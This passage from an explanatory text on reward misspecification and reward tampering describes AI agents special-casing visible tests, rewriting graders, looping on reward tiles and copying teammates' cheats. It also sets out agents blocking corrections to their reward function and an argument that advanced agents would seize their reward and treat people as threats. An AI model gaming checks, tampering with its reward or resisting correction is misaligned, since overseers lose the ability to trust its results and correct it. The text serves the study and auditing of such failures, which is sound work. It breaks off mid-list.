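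The policy needs memory. If a harness clears the agent's context between the two trades, the agent no longer knows that it gave up the egg, and it may accept the second trade. The trader can repeat this until the agent has lost a significant amount of money. So a real agent with incomplete preferences is safe from this only if it keeps a record of what it has turned down.

Several separate choices can show that an agent with this policy is not maximising a utility function, even though some utility function explains any single choice between the egg and the album. Suppose the agent chooses the egg over the album on one occasion, and the album over the egg plus a dollar on another. A utility function that explained both choices would have to rate the egg at least as high as the album, and the album at least as high as the egg plus a dollar. It would therefore rate the egg at least as high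 as the egg plus a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar. An experimenter would have to repeat the choices to rule out simple mistakes.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* gives an argument that doesn't involve money. It defines a consequentialist as an agent whose choice depends only on the ordered list of gambles it is offered. Such an agent is reflectively stable if the successor it chooses produces the same results as a successor that behaves like the agent itself. The essay proves that a consequentialist is reflectively stable exactly when it maximises expected utility.

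This avoids the question of whether an agent in a money pump minds paying. As the essay points out, someone who goes round in a circle between three cities may simply enjoy travelling. But the theorem doesn't answer Thornley's argument, because it applies only to agents that are consequentialist in this sense. An agent that remembers what it turned down isn't, since its choice also depends on the past. The theorem therefore excludes agents that use this memory to protect incomplete preferences.

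#### Does everything maximise some utility?

A different reply is that the conclusion is true but uninformative. For any deterministic policy, let the utility be 1 for histories in which the agent follows the policy and 0 for all others. Every agent that follows its policy then maximises expected utility, including one that shuts itself down immediately. If such utility functions are allowed, knowing that an agent is a maximiser doesn't help predict whether it will seek resources.

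Gustafsson discusses a version of this problem. The academic could claim that "job A when I could have kept it for free" is a different outcome from job A, to avoid the charge of inconsistency. Gustafsson replies that any behaviour would count as rational if we could divide outcomes this finely. His rule is to treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. To predict an AI system's behaviour, we need a more practical rule, which is to decide what the utility may depend on before looking at the behaviour.

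The claim can then be false. The simple debugging system, for example, repairs a module as soon as two reports in a row name it, so it repairs B after the reports A, B, B but runs another test after B, A, B. In both cases it has run three tests and the probability that the fault is in B is 0.8. If utility depends only on the number of tests, the module repaired and whether the repair is right, the two situations are identical, so no such utility makes repairing strictly better in one and testing strictly better in the other.

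Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, to test language models. The tester gives a model artificial choice problems and checks whether its answers satisfy a theorem's axioms. If they do, some utility function or set of probabilities fits the answers. The checks take polynomial time and need no human judgement about which answers are right. They don't show that the model uses such a function to decide, or that the same function fits its choices elsewhere.

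## Comparing the reward with what was wanted

Even if some reward expresses a goal exactly, the designer may write down a different one. The intended reward ranks behaviours as the designer would, and the proxy reward is the one the grader computes. A proxy is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from the intended reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers rely on proxies because what people want is expensive to measure, noisy and hard to observe.

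Suppose the grader in the fault-finding example can't tell directly whether a repair is correct, so it runs one visible test on the finished program and gives a reward of 10 if the test passes and −20 if it fails. This test is separate from the diagnostic tests the agent uses to locate the fault. A correct repair always passes and a wrong one always fails, so honest work has the same expected return, 5.29, under both rewards.

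But the agent can now write a patch that recognises the visible test's input and returns the expected answer. Writing this patch subtracts 1 from the return, and the patch always passes, so its proxy return is 9. The fault is still there, and the designer considers that as bad as a wrong repair, so the intended return is −21. An agent that maximises the proxy writes this patch immediately, without running any diagnostic tests.

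### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) made this precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_P$ and $J_I$ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and the intended reward. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_I(\pi') < J_I(\pi).$$

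In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one. Whether this can happen depends on what the agent can do. For example, the visible test is a perfect proxy until the agent can special-case it.

Their main theorem covers agents that can choose any randomised policy. For such agents, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does, unless one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. This is because expected return is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. If the two rewards rank any policies differently, and neither rates every policy the same, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

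Consider a simpler mistake, a proxy that leaves out the penalty for diagnostic tests:

| Policy | Intended return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Repair after one report | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Wait for a lead of two | 5.29 | 8.24 |
| Wait for a lead of three | 4.69 | 9.54 |
| Wait for a lead of two 72% of the time, otherwise guess | 2.41 | 4.53 |

The proxy is safe if the agent can only choose among the first three policies, because both rewards rank them in the same order. The rankings no longer agree if the agent can also wait for a lead of three, or if it can mix two of the first three policies at random. The mixture in the last row scores higher than repairing after one report does on the proxy reward, but lower on the true reward.

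The theorem shows that nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable in principle, but it doesn't establish how much harm results or whether training will find the harmful policy. Moving to the mixture lowers the company's intended return by only 0.59, while special-casing the visible test lowers it by 26.29. For a real system, we need to know how much intended return is lost under the policies that training reaches.

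### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Wang and colleagues describe how this happens in training. A higher proxy reward usually comes with better work at first, but stronger optimisation then pushes the system towards unusual outputs, where the proxy is less reliable.

Suppose the debugging agent special-cases the visible test in 1% of attempts and works honestly in the rest, waiting for a lead of two. A developer runs it several times on the same fault and keeps the attempt with the highest proxy score.

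| Attempts | Average proxy return of the chosen attempt | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 5.03 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 7.03 |
| 10 | 8.10 | 5.23 |
| 100 | 8.63 | −10.39 |
| 500 | 8.99 | −20.81 |

An honest attempt needs at least two diagnostic tests, so it can't score more than 8. With three attempts, the developer usually gets a correct repair that needed few tests. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one attempt special-cased the test, and such an attempt always scores highest, with 9. The proxy return rises all the way down the table, so the developer sees no sign of trouble. More optimisation widens the gap between the two returns only when the reward has a flaw that can be exploited. If special-casing were impossible, more attempts would bring both returns close to 8.

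Proxies can fail in several ways. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, use four categories from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: selecting the highest score also selects for luck. The best of many honest attempts overstates how well the agent will do on a new fault.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down at the extremes. A two-page bug report may be better than a two-line one, but a 200-page report isn't better still.
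- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing what it measures. Good repairs make tests pass, but forcing a test to pass doesn't repair anything.
- Adversarial: someone else exploits the measure. A supplier who knows which tests a customer uses can train an agent on them.

Special-casing is a causal failure. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that one can't tell from a bad outcome alone which mechanism produced it. The fix depends on the mechanism, because averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't stop an agent from special-casing a test.

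### Language models in gridworlds

The gap is hard to measure in real systems because the intended reward is usually unavailable. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem by adapting the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. A language model receives each grid as text and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. In five of the environments, the observed reward (the proxy) differs from a hidden reward that represents what the designers wanted.

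Çağatan and Zhao tested four models for 100 episodes per environment, without training them on the task. The table gives the average observed reward, then the hidden reward.

| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.81 / 0.41 | 28.09 / 13.39 | 22.49 / 5.39 | 25.80 / 12.30 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.55 / −45.92 | −33.36 / −17.77 | −8.92 / 30.41 | −1.64 / 41.27 |
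| Sokoban | 37.42 / 28.52 | 41.18 / 34.78 | 42.40 / 34.10 | 32.32 / 22.82 |
| Boat Race | −18.98 / −14.00 | 9.43 / 12.66 | −19.94 / −9.06 | 24.07 / 48.42 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.72 / 3.64 | 13.26 / 3.41 | 5.01 / 5.01 | 7.78 / 3.78 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short path to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30. The hidden reward always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present. The difference of 14.70 between the two rewards for GPT-5-mini means it crossed the tile unsupervised in 49 of the 100 episodes. But all four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were ignoring the penalty rather than taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

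In Boat Race, the agent should drive laps around a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back again. In one episode it continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps.

The averages alone would not have revealed the loop. GPT-5-mini's hidden reward in Boat Race is higher than its observed reward because the two are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other is a poor way to detect hacking here.

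A good hidden score can also be misleading. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile marked "I" may shut the agent down, and a safe agent doesn't avoid or disable the interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward of 41.27, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. It walked into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its safe behavior was accidental, and it might behave differently if it understood what the tile did.

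In the other four environments the two rewards are identical. All four models came close to the maximum in two of them, where the agent has to avoid water or a drink that makes its moves random. They did less well when other agents might be hostile, and all had negative average rewards when the layout of a lava field changed.

#### Did the models know the task?

The prompt may not have given the models enough information to work out what to do. It showed the current grid, recent moves and available actions, but not the objective or the rewards. Çağatan and Zhao left these out so that the models wouldn't recognise a famous test and imitate the safe answer, and because nobody can list every safe behaviour in advance. Those reasons are sensible, but a model that is given neither the objective nor the rewards can't be deliberately exploiting the difference between them.

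To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without that instruction. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem.

The evidence for this is weak. The instruction closed 54% of the gap between the two models, and the rest may be a difference in skill. The check also covered only one model in one environment, and that environment wasn't Absent Supervisor, where the observed reward was furthest above the hidden reward for all four models.

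### What training on the proxy changed

Training is a better test of Goodhart's law because the reward shapes the model's behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward in four of the environments. Their algorithm, GRPO, runs a model several times from the same starting point and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average.

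Before training, all four models did very badly in Absent Supervisor, with both rewards at −47 or lower. Afterwards, two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, although its training had not fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao's figures show the hidden reward rising by more than 60 points at both sizes, although they write that training fails to improve hidden performance. The observed reward rose even more, which opened the gap between the two.

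In Boat Race, the trained 7B and 14B models stepped back and forth on an arrow tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, saying the models are competent enough to find a decent strategy immediately and then never try a better one. This explanation fits Boat Race well because Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a higher observed reward, 24, by driving laps. A model that tried laps would have had no reason to return to stepping back and forth.

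Exploration explains less in Absent Supervisor. Reaching the goal earns 50 points minus one per step, so a model that crossed the penalty tile in every episode would have a hidden reward below 20. The 14B model's hidden reward was 25, so it sometimes took the safe path. Its scores are roughly what we would expect from a model that takes the safe path under supervision and the short one otherwise. More exploration can't fix this behaviour, because it is exactly what the observed reward favours.

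Çağatan and Zhao also tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them ten past steps instead of two, and rewarding randomness. None of these removed the failures. The two rewards agree in both the lava and water environments. Training worked in the lava environment, but in the water environment most models learned to walk into the water, because dying early lost fewer points than wandering around. Bad behaviour after training therefore doesn't prove that the reward was misspecified.

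### How often current agents cheat

Several groups now measure cheating by more capable agents on realistic tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute studied cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution.

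All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards such figures as lower bounds because the language model it uses to detect cheating may miss some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as capability.

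The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 and covers 20 models on more ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

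#### Cheating that spreads between agents

How often an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the test and told agents to report an impossible task. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

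When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may show agents how to cheat. Both probably contribute. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code shown was the same. But many agents copied rejected cheats, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

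Even describing the proxy to agents affected how often they cheated. When agents working alone were told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group, agents worked in teams with an empty record and were not told this, and 4 of 68 cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents then followed the rule on the next problem. In a separate experiment, however, agents who continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat often cheated again, 70% of the time compared with 32% for those who had seen an empty record.

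About 80% of the agents in the study were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Other models behaved differently, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The study shows that contagion can be strong, but not how common it is among deployed agents.

#### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Averaging the rates from these tests, or comparing different models' rates across them, would be a mistake. AISI counts attempts to cheat on tasks that normally have a legitimate solution, while Vaid counts only submissions that pass a faulty test, which agents cannot pass honestly. Small changes in the set-up also affect the rates. With no cheat in view, gpt-5.6-luna's rate was 7% in one of Vaid's experiments and 44% in another.

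The choice of tasks can change an agent's cheating rate even if the agent stays the same. In the fault-finding example, an agent that maximises the proxy repairs the program honestly if it starts out more than 29/30 sure where the fault is, because an honest repair is then worth more than 9. Otherwise it special-cases the test. The agent therefore cheats on 10% of the tasks in a benchmark where 90% of the faults are this obvious, and on all of them in a benchmark where none are.

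Even the ranking of models by how often they cheat can change between studies. In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 attempted to cheat slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (11.4% versus 9.1%). But Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety but did not calculate a pooled effect, because the studies used incompatible outcomes and protocols.

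### Auditing a reward

Before training, an engineer can list behaviours that would score well but that nobody wants. One way to find them is to look for the easiest way to earn each part of the reward without doing the work. The engineer then writes these behaviours as scripts and runs them through the real grader. For the debugging agent, the scripts might submit an empty patch, special-case the visible test or delete the feature it checks. If any of them outscores honest work, the reward needs fixing before training starts.

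This can find only the flaws that someone thinks of, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that others will remain. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in coding tasks so that a program can detect cheating. It also tests whether instructions prevent exploits they don't mention. Planted exploits are easy to count, but they may not resemble the ones an agent would find for itself.

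During training, the engineer should compare the proxy score with a score that has no influence on training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a task where this comparison is exact. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the problem or the program that checks the answer. The proxy is 1 if the program accepts the answer, and the true reward is 1 only if the model solves the original problem.

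Only two of the eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before repeating reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the checker, which is a common way to clean training data but keeps every successful hack. About 1.2% of the solutions were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B hacked more than 96% of the time, although Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever did. In the worst cases, the proxy score kept rising while the true score collapsed.

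Most real tasks don't have an exact true reward, so the held-out score is usually another proxy, such as a set of hidden tests or a human review. It may miss the same problems as the first proxy, and if developers keep choosing the model version that scores best on it, it becomes a target too. Both scores can rise together, as they did in Absent Supervisor, so the engineer should look for a widening gap between them as well as a falling held-out score. Rare hacks take many checks to find. If 1% of runs are hacks, a random sample of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing none, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 300 runs.

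The engineer should also read the best-scoring runs, since these are the ones training reinforces. In the fault-finding example, a score of 9 is suspicious because careful work never scores more than 8. But an agent that runs two diagnostic tests before special-casing the visible one scores 7, which looks ordinary. In Vaid's study, reviewers guarded against missing such cases by reading every submission that an automatic detector had flagged and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. An engineer should likewise read a random sample of the runs that look safe, because some may be safe only by accident.

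A model's explanations are of limited help in detecting cheating. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on deliberately wrong rewards, and a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. It is safer to check what the agent did, for example by running its patch on new inputs.

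The fix for a flaw found in the audit doesn't always have to be perfect. Suppose the grader now includes a hidden test that catches a special-cased patch with probability $c$, and a caught patch gets −20. Special-casing is then worth $9 - 30c$, so honest work is better once $c$ exceeds about 12%. If a caught patch gets 0 instead, the hidden test has to catch more than 37% of special-cased patches. In either case, the engineer has to repeat the audit, because the new reward may have flaws of its own.

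## Handling rewards the agent can change

In the last section, the grader was flawed but the agent couldn't change it. When the agent special-cased the visible test, the grader scored the patch as its code specified. An agent with wider permissions could edit the grader itself.

The formal reward function $R(s,a)$ is a mathematical function defined outside the environment, so no action can change it. In practice, the reward comes from a program, a model trained on people's ratings, or a person, and the agent may be able to affect any of them. Reward tampering means raising the received reward by changing the process that computes it or the inputs to that process.

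Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways this can happen:

- Changing the reward function: the agent edits the grader's code or overwrites its output. In a 1954 experiment, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Rats that could press a button to stimulate themselves forgot to eat and sleep.
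- Influencing the feedback that trains it: if the grader learns from an engineer's ratings, a debugging agent could write flattering reports or avoid a correction that would lower its score.
- Corrupting its inputs: a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. The reward function still works, but it is scoring a false position.

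Whether a change counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended. An engineer's correction also changes the reward function, and nothing in an ordinary MDP distinguishes it from an edit by the agent. The modeller therefore has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it should match the intended one.

### Drawing what the agent can influence

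A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a decision problem affect which others. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to compare proposals for safe AI. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow shows that one thing can affect another.

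An agent can have a reason to influence a variable in a diagram only if a path of arrows leads from one of the agent's decisions through that variable to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

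To represent tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a modifiable reward parameter $\Theta_t$, the setting of the reward function at step $t$. The agent receives $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, while the designer wants it to maximise $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the intended setting. The agent's action can now affect its next reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

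The designer wants the agent to earn its reward along the path through $S_2$, by changing the world. The path through $\Theta_2$ lets it earn more reward without doing the task.

Their main example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal}).$$

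The designer wants diamonds, so the intended settings are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Stepping on the user's tile corrects both settings. The grid also has a tile for each setting, and stepping on it switches that setting between 1 and −1.

An agent that maximises received reward sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal, it then receives a reward of 2 per step, compared with 0 under the intended settings.

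### Judging the future by the present reward function

Suppose the fault-finding agent can rewrite its grader. Doing so gives a reward of −1, but the rewritten grader gives a reward of 10 for any submission, even an empty patch, which the original grader scores 0. Rewriting the grader and submitting an empty patch therefore has a return of −1 + 10 = 9. Doing the task without rewriting the grader has an expected return of 5.29, so an agent that maximises expected return rewrites the grader.

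Now suppose the agent predicts what each plan would do to the world and scores the result with its current reward function. Rewriting the grader still subtracts 1 and the empty patch is worth 0, so the plan that combines them is worth −1. Rewriting the grader and then working honestly is worth 4.29. The agent does best by leaving the grader alone.

This is current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. At step $k$, the agent replaces

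$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The future settings $\Theta_t$ no longer enter the sum, so changing them doesn't directly increase what the agent is maximising.

#### Why the agent might resist correction

Future settings can still matter indirectly, because they determine what the agent will do later. Suppose an engineer realises that a wrong repair should carry a penalty of 200 instead of 20, and is about to update the grader. After the update, the agent will wait for a lead of four before repairing anything. By its present reward function, that plan is worth 3.27. If the agent can block the update for a reward of −1, it can wait for a lead of two and get 4.29, so it blocks the update. By the corrected reward function, blocking the update is worth −6.29 and accepting it is worth 2.57.

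This agent has no incentive to corrupt its reward function, but it does have an incentive to protect it, even if it contains mistakes. In the grid, such an agent walks around the user to avoid being corrected, and gathers rocks.

In the other version of the repair, the agent ignores how future changes to its reward function will affect its behaviour, and plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its present one. The debugging agent then expects 5.29 whether or not the update arrives. Blocking the update would only subtract 1, so the agent lets the engineer go ahead. After the update, it plans with the new penalty and waits for a lead of four.

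In the grid, this agent takes the direct route, which passes the user, and gathers diamonds after the user corrects it. This result depends partly on the layout, because the agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out. If the user had been standing elsewhere, it would have gathered rocks.

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. An agent that ignores future changes makes no effort to stop a disk error from corrupting its grader. Its plans can also be inconsistent, so that it pushes rocks into the goal for several steps and then takes them out again over several more.

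#### Conditions for the repair

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other systems can read the reward function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward function must also score the state of the world, not its own future settings. For an agent that plans around future changes to those settings, the settings must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change a setting just to see how the user reacts.

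The repair does not fix a misspecified reward. The special-cased patch from the last section is still worth 9 to an agent that uses its current reward function, because that function gives the patch 10. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that specifying a good reward is a separate problem.

The agent also has to predict outcomes and score them with a reward function it can query. Reinforcement learning for language models usually just reinforces whatever runs received high scores, so if a run that edited the grader received a score of 10, training reinforces the edit. To get the benefit of the repair, developers would have to build it into the training algorithm, or at least score each run with a copy of the grader that the run couldn't access.

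### The delusion box

An agent that cannot change its reward function may still be able to feed it false observations. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a delusion box, a device the agent can program to change observations from the world before it receives them. If the world produces observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives $o_t = d(o^e_t)$, where $d$ is the function the agent has chosen.

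"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers four idealised agents based on AIXI, each with access to a "delusion box" that lets it change its own observations, including its reward. One maximises reward, one pursues a goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations correctly, and one tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. All except the last use the box.

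For the reward maximiser, the argument takes a few lines. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to give a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

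$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If it could earn an average of 0.5 honestly, it needs to be at most two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing new about the outside world from observations it has written itself. However, it isn't much use as a debugger, since it has no reason to repair anything.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box guarantees the maximum reward as long as the agent's code stays intact, so the agent only has to protect its code. It keeps receiving accurate information about threats because it needs to fake only the reward.

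#### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than directly on its observations. Suppose the debugging agent can forge a log that shows its repair passing every test. A reward based on the log would increase. But the agent knows that it forged the log, so it doesn't become more confident that the fault is gone, and a reward based on that confidence wouldn't increase.

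This only works if the agent has an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this condition because inaccurate models cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

The condition that the grader can read the agent's beliefs correctly is harder to meet. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a belief state written as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the agent might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged grader would then reward the opposite behaviour. With a large neural network, the grader does not even have a labelled list of probabilities to read.

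In principle, a reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations also works. For example, the agent could receive it only if it has followed one particular policy that does the task. But a designer who could write down that policy could run it directly instead of using the reward to train an agent.

#### Checking for tampering

An engineer can detect a rewritten grader by keeping an untouched copy on another machine and using it to score finished work again. In the example above, the rewritten grader gives an empty patch 10 and the copy gives it 0. Rescoring doesn't detect corrupted inputs, because both graders read the same forged log. To detect those, the engineer has to take a new measurement, such as running the repaired program on fresh inputs. If the agent has influenced the person who rates its work, that person's new ratings may be wrong in the same way, so someone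 who has had no contact with the agent should do some of the rating.

Isolating or encrypting the grader removes many opportunities for tampering. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences will keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer agents with no reason to tamper.

### Would advanced agents intervene in their own reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards is likely to take control of those rewards. Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

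After any amount of experience with accurate rewards, the agent has at least two explanations for them. They might depend on how good the world is, or on the number that reaches the agent through the camera. Both explanations fit all its past rewards, so the agent can't use those rewards to tell which is right. If it holds a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera, only the second explanation correctly predicts the reward.

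Punishing attempts to tamper with the reward doesn't show the agent that it should pursue the designer's goal rather than the reward signal. If developers catch the agent and send it a reward of 0, it learns that getting caught makes the camera report a 0. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself is what matters.

#### When the experiment pays

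In the fault-finding example, the agent can have reason to try rewriting its grader even if it thinks the rewrite probably won't work. Suppose it has never rewritten its grader and thinks a rewrite has a 5% chance of working. If it works, the agent gains $9 - 5.29 = 3.71$ in every session. If it doesn't, the agent loses 6.29 once and returns to honest work. Trying it is worthwhile if the agent expects at least 33 sessions, since $0.05 \times 33 \times 3.71$ is more than $0.95 \times 6.29$. An agent that cares only about the present session would need to be more than 63% sure that the rewrite would work.

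The argument needs several assumptions, and the example grants most of them:

- The agent thinks of the explanation involving the signal, and training hasn't given it a strong bias against that explanation.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, including about the value of experiments.
- Experiments are cheap compared with what it could gain.
- Its actions are varied enough that some way of controlling the reward exists.
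- It can outmanoeuvre the people who would try to stop it.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues write that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". Once the agent controls its reward, it can gain only by making that control more secure, like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. People are among the threats because they might switch the agent off or take back the grader. They also use resources that the agent could put towards protecting its control.

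#### Objections

The most basic objection is that the argument assumes an agent that tries to maximise its reward, but training with rewards may not produce one. A network rewarded for correct repairs during training might come to aim at correct repairs, or just have habits that lead to them. Whether trained systems seek reward is an empirical question that the idealised argument doesn't answer.

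The assumption about bias is also open to dispute. If an agent's training included no successful tampering, the agent may never seriously consider the signal as its goal. Cohen and colleagues show that the evidence doesn't rule out that goal, but many other goals fit it too, so something else has to determine which one the agent adopts.

Current-reward-function optimisation avoids the argument differently. It gives the agent its reward function as code, so the agent has nothing to infer from rewards. But the designer has to be able to write the function down, and if the function takes camera images as input, the delusion box problem returns.

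Engineers can most easily affect whether the last two assumptions hold. A debugging agent with three actions and no network access can't defeat anyone, but this protection weakens as people give agents more permissions to make them more useful.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and their concerns about each. The remedies include shortening the agent's planning horizon, training it to imitate people, making it averse to risk, and having it infer what people want from their behaviour. Another is quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions in some trusted range instead of always taking the best. A short horizon helps because it raises the required confidence, from 5% to 63% in the figures above, but it also stops the agent from planning anything useful that takes longer.

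### When the reward comes from a person who changes

If the reward function is a person's judgement, there may be no fixed correct setting to protect. People change their minds, and an AI system that talks to them every day can affect how. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward MDP. It is a tuple $(S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta)$, where

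- $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before;
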